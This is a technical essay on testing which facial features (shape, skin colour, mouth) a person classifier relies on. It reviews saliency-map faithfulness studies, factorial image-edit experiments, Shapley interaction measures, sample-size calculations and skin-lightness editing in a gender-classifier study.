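Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that maps are ambiguous partly because nobody states which question they answer. A map may explain why a network answered "husky", or why it answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". It may also concern one class, such as huskies, or a whole group, such as dogs. Fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

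A person classifier with a single raw score allows only one contrast, person against no person, and the ordinary map already covers it. A detector with several outputs allows more contrasts. Elisha and colleagues use a version of Grad-CAM that contrasts two classes, and one could apply the same idea to a detector with outputs for both people and shop mannequins.

Subtracting the mannequin score from the person score would cancel the evidence that the two classes share, probably including much of the outline. Suppose a difference of 0.4 remains on the cheek. It could come from skin colour that adds 0.4 to "person" and nothing to "mannequin", or equally from a face shape that adds 0.9 to "person" and 0.5 to "mannequin". The map now addresses a more precise question, but it still gives only one number per location, which cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

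Elisha and colleagues also propose four scores for judging such maps, and test ten mapping methods on four networks. For each score, they black out the most highlighted 10 per cent of the pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90, and measure how the outputs change. Blacking out a cheek removes both its colour and its shading, so even a perfect result would confirm only that the map had highlighted the right place.

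### Whether the map is faithful

So far we have assumed that the numbers on the map are correct, but that has to be checked separately. Zhou and colleagues describe how researchers often judge a map by whether it marks what a person would expect, or by removing the pixels it ranks highest and seeing how the score changes. But a network can reach the right answer from unexpected evidence, so agreement with people shows only that a map is plausible. A more direct test is to plant a feature that the network has to use and see whether the map marks it.

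Zhou and colleagues took photographs of easily confused bird species and gave each one of two labels at random, so that nothing in the photographs could predict the label. They then altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the hue of a vertical stripe. A network that reaches high accuracy on these images must use the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95 per cent accurate. For those 70, nearly all of a saliency map's total value should fall in the area where the alteration could appear.

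None of the five mapping methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels by a rule from game theory. It put 69 per cent of its total in the right area. A map of random numbers would have put about 40 per cent there, because that area took up 40 per cent of the image on average. The maps were also often better at marking a watermark that was present than the place where one was missing. This suggests that a person classifier's maps may be particularly misleading about "no person" decisions.

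A network may not use a planted feature, which is why the random labels matter. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100 per cent training accuracy on images with planted objects at the centre and the edge, but used only the ones at the edge. A faithful map of that network should not highlight the centre, and a test that counted both objects as relevant would wrongly give the map a lower score.

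In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) checked which rule each network had learned before judging its maps. Their images contained up to three objects (a letter, a large box and a small box). When the rule involved a single object, most methods put, on average, more than half of the map's total saliency on that object. Plain gradients were an exception, although they produce some of the sharpest maps, so a sharp map isn't necessarily faithful.

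Every method did worse when the rule involved several objects. Under one rule, the answer depended on the small box if the large box was present, and on the letter if the large box was absent. Maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule. These objects lay in different places, so overlap can't explain the failure. A person classifier that depends on the mouth only when the outline is poor would follow this kind of rule, and its map might not even identify the right places.

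Casper and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that recognise everyday objects. They retrained the networks to give a photograph an unrelated label, such as "bullfrog", when a small picture, such as a smiley, was pasted into it. The pasted picture was 64 pixels square, the size of the face in the original example. They made maps of 100 photographs with 16 methods and measured how closely each map correlated with the pasted picture's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which traces contours in the photograph without using the network.

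An earlier version of the comparison measured each map's average error against the true location, and included a blank map of zeros. All the methods except occlusion lost to the blank map almost every time. This is weak evidence against them, because the pasted picture covers only 8 per cent of the image, which gives the blank map an average error of 0.08. A map with a value of 1 on the picture and 0.1 everywhere else would correlate perfectly with the true location but still lose, with an error of 0.09. The edge detector is therefore the more informative comparison.

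Grad-CAM is also harder to apply to vision transformers, whose internal values don't come as ready-made grids of channels. Adapting it means choosing which values to use, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six candidate points within a single block of the network. The choice matters because each block mixes information between patches, so deeper values are less closely tied to one location. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to these networks, most of which don't fully explain how they adapted it. The audit covers reporting, so it doesn't show that the maps are wrong, but readers often can't know what the numbers in them represent.

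Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested saliency maps on a transformer-based detector of AI-generated photographs. They blurred the areas that each map ranked highest and checked whether the detector's score fell further than it did with a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 beat the random map on 200 locally edited photographs, and 8 beat it on 60 fully generated ones. Occlusion and RISE, a related method that hides many random parts of the image at once, performed best. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage over the random map.

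These rankings may not carry over to person classifiers, partly because the signs of AI generation are spread across the picture, while a face fills only part of it. They also depend on the detector. No map beat the random map on an earlier detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On that detector, replacing the highlighted areas with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the result for one family of methods. Even so, a Grad-CAM map of a person classifier needs its own check before anyone relies on it, and occlusion is a reasonable second map to compare it with.

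### What a perfectly faithful map would leave open

Two of the alterations that Zhou and colleagues planted also show why even a faithful map can't show which property of a region a network used. One shifts the hue of a vertical stripe, and the other fills a vertical stripe with random noise. Suppose one network relies on the hue and another on the noise, with the stripe in the same position. A perfect map would put all its value inside the stripe in both cases, so the two maps could be identical, and both would get a perfect score for faithfulness.

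If one person classifier used the colour of a cheek and another used its shading, a perfectly faithful map would correctly mark the cheek for both.

### What a reliable map can rule out

A reliable map can still save a lot of work by showing that the face was not the main evidence. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which sees more cancer cases and stamps the time in the corner of its images. The detector might learn to use the timestamp. A person classifier could similarly learn to use captions if many of its training photographs of people came from a news site that prints them.

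If a square over the face leaves the score at 0.95, while one over the caption lowers it to 0.30, then the classifier didn't need the outline, the skin colour or the mouth for this decision, because the first square hid all three. These features overlap, so a map can't separate them, but a single cool region is evidence against them all. The sensible next test would use photographs without captions, and experiments on lip colour could wait. If the torso were the warm region instead, clothing and body outline would be the first features to test.

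A classifier can still use a region that it does not need. If either a face or a torso is enough for it, its score will hold when a square covers only one of them, so both regions may look unimportant on the map. Zhou and colleagues warn of the same problem in tests that remove parts of an image in sequence, where the first of two inputs to be removed appears useless if either one is enough. Covering the face and the torso together would reveal the dependence.

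## What experiment would tell shape, skin colour and mouth apart?

The most direct experiment is to make eight versions of each photograph, covering every combination of face shape, skin colour and mouth kept or removed, and compare the classifier's scores. Masking the whole face compares only two of these versions, the one with all three features and the one with none. The other six show which features the score depends on and how they combine.

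### The eight versions

The table shows how six simple rules would score each version. "Any two" means the classifier needs at least two of the features, and "any one" means it needs only one, no matter which.

| Features present | Shape only | Colour only | Mouth only | All three | Any two | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour, mouth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour, mouth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
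| Shape, mouth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape, colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mouth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two columns are the same. The eight scores would identify any of the 256 possible rules, because each rule is a list of eight scores.

Removing one feature at a time from the full photograph, which covers only the top four rows, is not enough to show which features every classifier uses. It works for the single-feature rules and for "all three", where every removal takes the score to 0. But "any two" and "any one" both score 1 in all four rows, so neither classifier seems to use any feature, although both use all three. The features are redundant in these two classifiers, so the remaining ones can stand in for whichever one is removed.

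Images with a single feature separate the "any one" rule, which scores them 1, from the "any two" rule, which scores them 0. For example, a black-and-white photograph of somebody in a surgical mask has little left except shape, so an "any one" classifier should find the person and an "any two" classifier should not.

Single-feature images aren't enough either, since a classifier that needs all three features and one that needs any two both score 0 on all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same two limitations in language models, where researchers switch off or restore internal components instead of editing a picture. If an output needs both of two components, switching off either one changes it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough, the results are reversed.

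*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods which knock out parts of a network one at a time probably miss more than people expect, because of redundancy, and that only testing every combination guarantees finding the whole mechanism. Its examples are network components, but the argument applies equally to features of a photograph.

Testing in both directions also distinguishes whether a feature is sufficient from whether it is needed. If a patch of skin colour raises the score of an otherwise empty image, colour is sufficient to raise it there, but the classifier may not have needed colour in the original photograph. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a claim about need concerns a specific input, so the test should compare versions of the same photograph, not averages over different photographs.

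Each extra feature doubles the number of versions. Splitting skin colour into lightness and hue makes 16, and adding hair as well makes 32, so it is worth choosing the features carefully.

### Why one number per feature is not enough

Eight scores are awkward to report, and it is tempting to reduce them to one importance value per feature. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a payment among people who earned it together. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it, the features arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the change in score on its arrival, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For shape this works out as

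$$\phi_S=\tfrac13\big[g(1,0,0)-g(0,0,0)\big]+\tfrac16\big[g(1,1,0)-g(0,1,0)\big]+\tfrac16\big[g(1,0,1)-g(0,0,1)\big]+\tfrac13\big[g(1,1,1)-g(0,1,1)\big]$$

Under "any one", only the first bracket equals 1, so shape gets 1/3. Under "any two", the two middle brackets equal 1, so shape gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Under "all three", only the last bracket equals 1, so shape again gets 1/3. The features are interchangeable in each rule, so colour and the mouth also get 1/3. A graded classifier that adds a third of a point for each feature has the same values. All four classifiers therefore give the same three values, although they would fail on quite different people.

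Values for pairs of features help only partly. The Shapley interaction index measures how much more two features contribute together than separately, averaged over which other features are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index, whose values always add up to the total change in score. The table shows both indices for the four classifiers.

| Rule | Shapley value per feature | Shapley interaction per pair | Shapley-Taylor per feature | Shapley-Taylor per pair |
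|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Any one | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Equal shares, added | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley interaction index gives "any two" a zero, as if its features didn't interact. When the mouth is missing, shape and colour are useful only together, which counts as +1. When the mouth is present, either one is enough, which counts as −1, and the index averages the two values. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this case against the index, and *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) repeats the objection.

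Shapley-Taylor values remove that confusion, but if they stop at pairs, they are identical for the rules "all three" and "any two". Adding the group of three would distinguish these rules, but the summary would then have about as many numbers as the original table. It is simplest to publish all eight average scores and add a summary only if somebody needs one.

### Making the difficult images

Painting over the lips or recolouring a face is fairly simple, but removing the shape of the face while keeping skin colour or a mouth is harder. The table gives one way to make each altered version.

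| Features present | How to make the image |
|---|---|
| Shape, colour | Paint over the lips in matching skin colour |
| Shape, mouth | Give the skin a hue that no person has, keeping its brightness pattern and leaving the lips alone |
| Shape | Recolour the skin and paint over the lips in the new colour |
| Colour, mouth | Replace the face with a skin-coloured patch and paste the mouth onto it |
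| Colour | Use the same patch without the mouth |
| Mouth | Paste the mouth onto a patch of the unnatural hue |
| None | Use the unnaturally coloured patch alone |

The patch needs an irregular or blurred edge, because a neat oval would bring back the outline of a face. Its area and average brightness should match those of the face it replaces. The "none" version also has a patch, so that any effect of having a strange blob in the picture cancels out when the researcher compares the two patches.

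A flat patch of colour lacks the fine texture of skin. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, 2017) used faces scrambled by Portilla and Simoncelli's method in a brain-imaging study of young monkeys. The method generates a texture with local patterns like the original's but without its layout. A colour version could produce skin without a face, provided that the researcher first paints over the lips to keep their colour out of the texture.

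Neuroscientists have also swapped parts between faces. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* cut ten photographs of monkeys into parts and recorded how single neurons responded to the parts alone and to faces with swapped parts. Its "mouth" included the jaw and nose. Swapping that part in a test of the person classifier would change the shape of the face as well as the mouth, so the cut should follow the edge of the lips.

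Cartoon faces offer tighter control. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* describes faces assembled from seven parts, including a face outline and a mouth, with 19 adjustable measurements. The researchers generated 5,000 random faces and, for each measurement, averaged a network unit's responses over the other measurements. This averaging would hide redundancy, as a Shapley value does. A person classifier trained on photographs may also react differently to cartoons than to real faces, so cartoons are better as a second check.

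If a torso is enough for a high score, all eight versions will score about 0.95 and the experiment will show nothing about the face. In the running example, covering the face lowered the score to 0.15, which leaves plenty of room for the versions' scores to differ. When covering the face has little effect, it is better to start with close crops that leave out the body, although they test the classifier on a different kind of image.

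### How many photographs

Real scores vary from one photograph to the next, so the experiment needs enough photographs to separate a small average change from chance. For paired comparisons, in which each edited image is compared with its own original, the approximate number is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest average change worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\sigma=0.2$:

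$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.04}{0.0004}=784$$

So the experiment needs about 784 photographs, preferably of different people, and 6,272 scores for the eight versions. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 125 photographs, and detecting a change of 0.01 would take 3,136. The value of 0.2 is an assumption and should be replaced with one measured in a small pilot run.

Comparing all seven edited versions with the original gives seven chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level by seven allows for this, but raises the number of photographs needed to about 1,246. Testing whether the effect of removing the mouth depends on whether skin colour is present means comparing two changes with each other. If the two changes vary independently, this takes twice as many photographs as testing one change.

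*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* stresses that a non-significant result is only an absence of evidence for a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of 0.02, a researcher could claim that the mouth makes no meaningful difference if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. If the true change is zero and $\sigma$ is again 0.2, the researcher needs about 856 photographs for an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion.

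An average can also hide a serious failure. A mean fall of 0.02 could come from a fall of 0.02 in every photograph, or from a fall of 0.4 in one photograph out of twenty and no change in the rest. The results should therefore include the spread of changes across photographs as well as the mean.

Squashing the raw score into the range 0 to 1 can also make features look redundant when they are not. If a classifier's raw score starts at −3 and rises by 3 for each feature present, the squashed score is 0.998 with all three features, 0.953 with two, 0.5 with one and 0.047 with none. Removing one feature lowers the squashed score by only 0.045 and removing a second lowers it by another 0.453, although each removal lowers the raw score by exactly 3. Both scores are worth reporting, because the squashed score shows whether the classifier would still find the person and the raw score gives a better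 picture of how the features combine.

### Does the prototype stand for colour or shape?

The closest published method comes from bird recognition. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) studied ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. The network displays each prototype beside the matching part of the new image, but a viewer can't tell whether they match because of colour, shape or something else. Someone looking at a highlighted face has the same difficulty.

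Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. For every prototype the network finds the most similar place in a 7 by 7 grid of cells. If $d$ is the distance between that place and the prototype, measured in the network's internal values, the similarity score is

$$g=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The researchers then made five altered copies of each photograph:

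- For contrast, they blended the photograph with its average grey.
- For saturation, they blended it with its own black-and-white version.
- For hue, they shifted every pixel's hue.
- For shape, they warped the picture with horizontal and vertical waves.
- For texture, they applied a noise-removal filter, which smooths fine detail and largely keeps the outline.

The importance of a property is $g-\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the similarity at the same place in the image after the edit. For example, if shifting the hue increases $d$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the similarity falls from about 2.40 to 1.47, so hue has an importance of 0.93. To measure how important a property is to a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues averaged its importance over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched the prototype well. Without this weighting, photographs that don't contain the relevant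 part would pull the average towards zero, because their similarity is low before and after any edit.

One prototype showed a bird's webbed feet. Hue was its most important property and shape mattered little, although a person would probably take it to stand for webbed feet. When Nauta and colleagues looked at the photographs of other species that matched this prototype most strongly, they found red feet. Another prototype appeared to stand for a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye. These checks are persuasive, though they cover a few selected prototypes and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

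The method has a weakness in how it sets the strength of the edits. A drastic warp would have more effect than a faint shift in hue, so some matching is necessary. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the edits until each moved the network's internal values by the same average distance, 0.0002. But this measures an edit's strength by the response of the network under study. A network that hardly responds to hue gets a larger hue shift than one that responds strongly, which cancels part of the difference that the experiment should reveal.

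This objection doesn't apply to comparisons between prototypes, because all 2,000 were tested with the same hue edit. We can reasonably conclude that hue matters more to the red-feet prototype than to most others. The claim that hue matters more than shape to that prototype does depend on how the edits were matched, so its main support is the follow-up photographs. For person classifiers, it would be better to set the strength of the edits without using the network, for instance from how much skin hue varies between people, so that two classifiers could be tested with identical edits.

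To show that their importance scores were stable, Nauta and colleagues computed them once from the training photographs and once from the test photographs. They report that a Welch t-test found no significant difference, with p-values below $3.5^{-11}$, probably a misprint for $3.5\times10^{-11}$. In this test a small p-value is evidence that the two averages differ, so the reported p-values contradict the claim. They may be from some other test, or the difference may be real but tiny, since even a very small difference can be significant with 2,000 prototypes.

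The scores may well be stable, but even a large p-value wouldn't have shown it. The test compares the average over all prototypes, which could stay the same while some prototypes' scores rose and others fell. A better analysis would pair each prototype's two scores and use an equivalence test on the differences.

Nauta and colleagues altered one property at a time and left combinations to future work. A prototype that matched on either hue or shape could therefore score low on both. They also acknowledge that removing texture may slightly alter shape.

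Two later designs make the network itself show which features it uses. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) represents each prototype with several patches, so a viewer can notice, for example, that all the patches are the same shade of blue. *LucidPPN* (2024) separates colour from shape and texture and displays them separately. Both require a new kind of classifier, so they can't show which features an existing person classifier uses.

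### Checking the edits

The results of an edit experiment are reliable only if the edits are good. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026), which tests face-recognition systems that judge whether two photographs show the same person, sets three requirements for an edited face. It must be valid, meaning that it has no unnatural distortions and still shows the same person; correct, meaning that the intended change took place; and specific, meaning that nothing else changed.

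Specificity was hard to achieve. Image generators produced the edited faces and other models checked them. Of the 26,733 pairs that met the first two requirements, only 11,821 also met the third, specificity. When Ramesh and colleagues put the unspecific pairs back in, the error rates of the recognition systems rose for most combinations of edit and demographic group. In that task, unspecific edits made the systems look more sensitive to the named features than they were.

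The automatic checks were far from perfect. In a survey, at least one respondent agreed with the checker on 84 per cent of the pairs it had accepted, but a majority agreed on only 63 per cent. The checkers were 46.7 per cent accurate when they compared the skin tones of East Asian women. Skin colour is one of the three candidates, so people should inspect at least a sample of the skin-colour edits.

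An image edit can be specific to sex and still alter shape, skin and mouth together, in which case it cannot separate them. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), a generator followed instructions such as "turn the woman into a man", and human annotators checked that sex had changed and other attributes had not. The annotators' guidelines list jawline, skin texture and lip fullness among the signs of sex, so an edit could change all three and still pass the check.

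Editing can also change a picture by accident. Many methods first translate a photograph into a generator's internal code and then rebuild it. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows three faces whose profile, eyes or hair changed just from being rebuilt. A sham edit reveals such changes by sending the photograph through the same process without changing the feature, for example by painting the lips over in their own colours. If removing the lips lowers the score by 0.06 and the sham lowers it by 0.05, the missing lips account for about 0.01.

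Editing a feature gradually gives another check. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of how people and vision-language models extend the names of unfamiliar objects, blended a new texture into an object in 20 steps. The lips in a face could be faded in similar steps. If a classifier depends on them, its score should usually fall as they disappear. A sudden drop after the faintest edit would suggest that it was reacting to a trace of the editing.

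Some of the eight versions can't meet the validity requirement. No natural photograph has a skin-coloured patch where a face should be, and a network may react erratically to images unlike its training images. The best protection is to make each difficult version in several ways, such as a flat patch and a scrambled one, or green skin and blue skin. If the score depends heavily on which kind of patch the researcher used, the experiment hasn't yet measured the effect of skin colour.

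The list of features may also be incomplete. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* describes an edit that reversed a perceived-gender classifier's answer and visibly shortened the person's hair. The importance scores didn't show this change because hair length wasn't on the list. In the eight-version design, a high score for the "none" version indicates that the classifier is using evidence other than the three features.

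### Trying the experiment on known classifiers

A positive control is a classifier built to use a known feature, which the test must identify. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on such classifiers before analysing the real one. Their advice was about saliency maps and similar methods, but it is just as sensible for an edit experiment.

Building a control takes care because a network may ignore a planted feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models in which some features should matter more than others. Zhou and colleagues doubt that such planting is always enough. They examined an earlier test in which dogs and birds always appeared on different backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could identify the class from the animal alone or the background alone, so nobody could say that the background was the correct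 explanation.

A better training set for a colour-only control network contains all eight versions in equal numbers, labelled "person" whenever skin colour is present. Shape and mouth then carry no information about the label, so a network that is right nearly every time must be using the colour edit. The experiment should reproduce the "colour only" column of the table when run on this network. If it doesn't, the experiment is faulty, and there is no point yet in applying it to the real classifier.

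Controls for the combined rules are worth having because simpler tests fail to distinguish those rules. The researcher should check accuracy on each of the eight versions separately, since overall accuracy can mislead. The "any one" rule labels seven of the eight versions "person", so a network that always answers "person" is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Under the "any two" rule, a network that uses only shape is right 75 per cent of the time.

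A control might also learn the marks left by the editing software instead of the feature. Testing it on images edited with a different method would expose that. Success on the controls shows that the images carry the right information and that the analysis works. But the controls were trained on edited pictures and the person classifier probably was not, so the real classifier could still give odd results on a green face.

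### Classifiers reached through an interface

Like occlusion, the experiment needs only images and scores, so it works on a classifier that a company sells as an online service without revealing the network's internal values. Ramesh and colleagues tested two commercial face-recognition systems, AWS Rekognition and Face++, by sending pairs of photographs through their public interfaces and recording the similarity scores.

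If the service returns a score $p$ between 0 and 1 and computes it with the usual logistic function, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ recovers the raw score. Rounding limits this, because differences between clear photographs are lost if the service reports 1.00 for all of them. If the service returns only a label, the researcher can compare the share of photographs labelled "person" in each of the eight versions, but will miss any change in score that doesn't move a photograph across the threshold. The company may also replace its model partway through, which the researcher can check for by sending some of the original photographs again at the end and seeing whether their scores have moved.

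## How can dependence on skin colour be tested?

A person classifier could depend on skin hue, which is the colour apart from brightness, or on skin lightness. Hue varies much less between people than lightness does. A classifier that requires a human skin hue will miss people in black-and-white photographs, and this dependence can be tested by rotating the hue of images or converting them to greyscale. A classifier that depends on a certain skin lightness will miss people whose skin is much darker or lighter, which can be tested by shifting the lightness.

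Testing only hue or only lightness can give a badly wrong answer. If a classifier accepts any pixel with a human hue, however bright, then lightening or darkening the face doesn't change its score. A researcher who tested only lightness would conclude that skin colour didn't matter, even though the classifier uses only hue. Conversely, turning the skin blue at constant brightness doesn't change the input to Viola and Jones's greyscale face detector, but the detector could still do badly on faces darker than those in its training images.

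### Separating hue from lightness

A pixel's red, green and blue values all affect its brightness. To edit hue and lightness separately, software first converts them to other coordinates. A common choice is YCrCb:

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B,\quad Cr=128+0.713(R-Y),\quad Cb=128+0.564(B-Y)$$

$Y$ is the brightness, or luminance. $Cr$ is higher for redder pixels and $Cb$ for bluer ones, and both are 128 for any grey. The table shows three edits of the cheek pixel from the earlier example.

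| Version | Red, green, blue | Y | Cr | Cb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 150, 130 | 163 | 155 | 110 |
| Greyscale | 163, 163, 163 | 163 | 128 | 128 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | 125, 175, 195 | 163 | 101 | 146 |
| Darkened by 60 | 140, 90, 70 | 103 | 155 | 110 |

The greyscale and rotated versions have the original brightness, so a classifier that responds only to brightness would give the grey and pale blue pixels the original score. The darkened version has the original $Cr$ and $Cb$, so the darkened pixel's score would not change if the classifier responded only to hue.

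Two useful tests are converting the skin to greyscale, which removes its hue, and rotating the hue in steps, which changes it. The results may differ because a classifier trained partly on black-and-white photographs might still give a high person score with grey skin but a lower one with blue skin. If the score holds for small rotations and falls once the hue leaves the range of human skin, the classifier probably needs a human hue. Rotating the hue of a shirt of similar size by the same amount provides a control, because a similar fall would suggest that any unusual colour lowers the score.

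Researchers in object recognition suppress colour by making the whole photograph greyscale. This is easy, but it removes the colour of the lips, clothes and background as well as the skin. Two more versions of the photograph can help separate these effects, one with only the skin in grey and one with only the skin in colour. If the score falls only when the skin is grey, skin hue is the likely cause. If it falls only when everything else is grey, the cause is some other colour.

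### Editing only the skin

These edits need a mask, which marks the pixels that the software should change. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, built a suitable one to measure skin tone in 3,200 pictures from two image generators. It works as follows:

1. Software places 468 landmarks on the face.
2. It draws a boundary around the cheeks, jaw and bridge of the nose.
3. It cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
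4. It extends the area upwards to cover the forehead, in proportion to the height of the face, stopping short of the hair.

Leaving the lips out of the edit keeps their colour fixed, but the edit still changes the contrast between the lips and the skin. A lip pixel with values of 180, 90 and 90 has a luminance of 117, so it is darker than the original cheek at 163. Darkening the cheek to 103 makes the lips lighter than the skin around them, which reverses the usual pattern. A researcher should therefore repeat the lightness edit with the lips painted over. If the score falls by the same amount, the changed contrast at the mouth did not cause the fall.

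Darkening the skin can also change the outline of the face. Suppose the cheek has a brightness of 163 and the wall behind it has a brightness of 100. Darkening the skin by 60 reduces the difference from 63 to 3, and the edge of the face almost disappears. A lower score could then mean that the classifier gives higher scores to lighter skin, or that it uses the outline, which is now too faint to detect. Darkening the wall by 60 as well restores the difference. If the score recovers, the classifier was responding to contrast.

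A mask of the face also misses the neck, arms and hands, so a classifier could still use the original skin colour there. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) provides photographs in which annotators have outlined 28 kinds of body part and clothing, including the arms. A researcher could use those outlines to edit all the visible skin at once.

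Lighting and make-up make it harder to give the skin a particular tone. Balestrio corrected for coloured light by treating the brightest pixels of the background as white, but the mask included blush on the cheeks, which made the measured skin colour redder. These problems matter less when the researcher compares two versions of one photograph, since the light and make-up are the same in both.

### The lightness experiment on a gender classifier

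Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) edited skin lightness in an experiment reported in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Their task was gender classification, which means labelling a given face as a man's or a woman's, so the results don't transfer directly to a person classifier, although the method and its weaknesses do.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether skin itself was the reason. They closely followed Buolamwini and Gebru's image set, collecting 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled 507 people as darker-skinned and 697 as lighter-skinned. The portraits were similar in pose, lighting and expression.

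IBM's Watson service classified 82.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent of the lighter-skinned women and over 99 per cent of both groups of men. Watson gives each face a score between 0 and 1 for being male, and scores below 0.5 count as female.

Muthukumar and colleagues plotted $Y$, $Cr$ and $Cb$ for the skin pixels. $Cr$ and $Cb$ fell in narrow ranges that looked similar for lighter and darker people, and nearly all the variation was in $Y$. The researchers therefore changed only $Y$, in two ways.

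The luminance mode shift finds the most common $Y$ value among the skin pixels, subtracts it from a chosen new value, and adds the difference to the image's luminance. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 255 become 255. The method is fast, but some of the resulting faces looked unnatural.

The other method, optimal transport, gives the skin the distribution of $Y$ values from another portrait while changing the image as little as possible. With a single value per pixel, this means ranking the skin pixels by brightness and giving each one the value at the same rank in the other portrait. The results looked more realistic, but each edit took 30 seconds to a minute, so Muthukumar and colleagues used only ten target portraits. Sorting would solve the problem as they state it almost instantly, so a repeat of the study could use many more.

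They lightened the skin in images of darker-skinned women and darkened it in images of lighter-skinned women, then compared each woman's original score with her average score across the edited images. "Flipped" in the table means that a darker-skinned woman became correctly classified or a lighter-skinned woman became misclassified.

| Edit | Scores that moved by 0.1 or less | Flipped | 95% confidence interval for the mean change |
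|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, mode shift | 86.6% | 5 of 212 | −0.013 to 0.015 |
| Darker-skinned women, optimal transport | 76.6% | 9 of 212 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Lighter-skinned women, mode shift | 96.3% | 0 of 296 | −0.010 to 0.001 |
| Lighter-skinned women, optimal transport | 92.1% | 2 of 296 | −0.035 to 0.016 |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classification, and point instead to the structure and make-up of the lips, eyes and cheeks. "Minimal" is too strong, but the figures suggest that lightness doesn't explain most of the gap. Most scores barely moved, and most of the women whom Watson had confidently labelled male were still labelled male after lightening.

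One of the four intervals, from −0.071 to −0.003, excludes zero. If the change is the new score minus the old one, lightening with optimal transport, the more realistic method, made Watson slightly more likely to classify these women as female. Allowing for the four tests widens the interval to roughly −0.080 to 0.006, which includes zero, so the evidence for this effect is inconclusive. If changes of up to 0.02 in either direction count as negligible, both mode-shift intervals lie within that range, but neither optimal-transport interval does, so a larger effect with that method can't be ruled out.

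Watson misclassified about 37 of the 212 darker-skinned women, an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. Optimal transport corrected 9 of these errors, about a quarter. If it caused no new errors, accuracy would rise to 86.8 per cent, narrowing the 16-percentage-point gap between the two groups of women by about 4 points. Some of the 9 women may have had scores so close to 0.5 that any edit would have flipped them, and a sham edit would have shown how many.

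Even the mode shift, which changed scores by close to zero on average, moved 13.4 per cent of the darker-skinned women's scores by more than 0.1, presumably some up and others down. Watson therefore probably used skin lightness on some of these faces, although lightness accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy.

### What the mode shift changed

As written, the mode shift adds the difference to the luminance of the whole image. The skin pixels determine the size of the shift, but the hair, eyes, lips and background all change by the same amount. If the skin goes from 80 to 140, a wall at 100 goes to 160 and is still 20 brighter than the skin. Every difference in brightness between two places stays the same, except where pixels reach 0 or 255.

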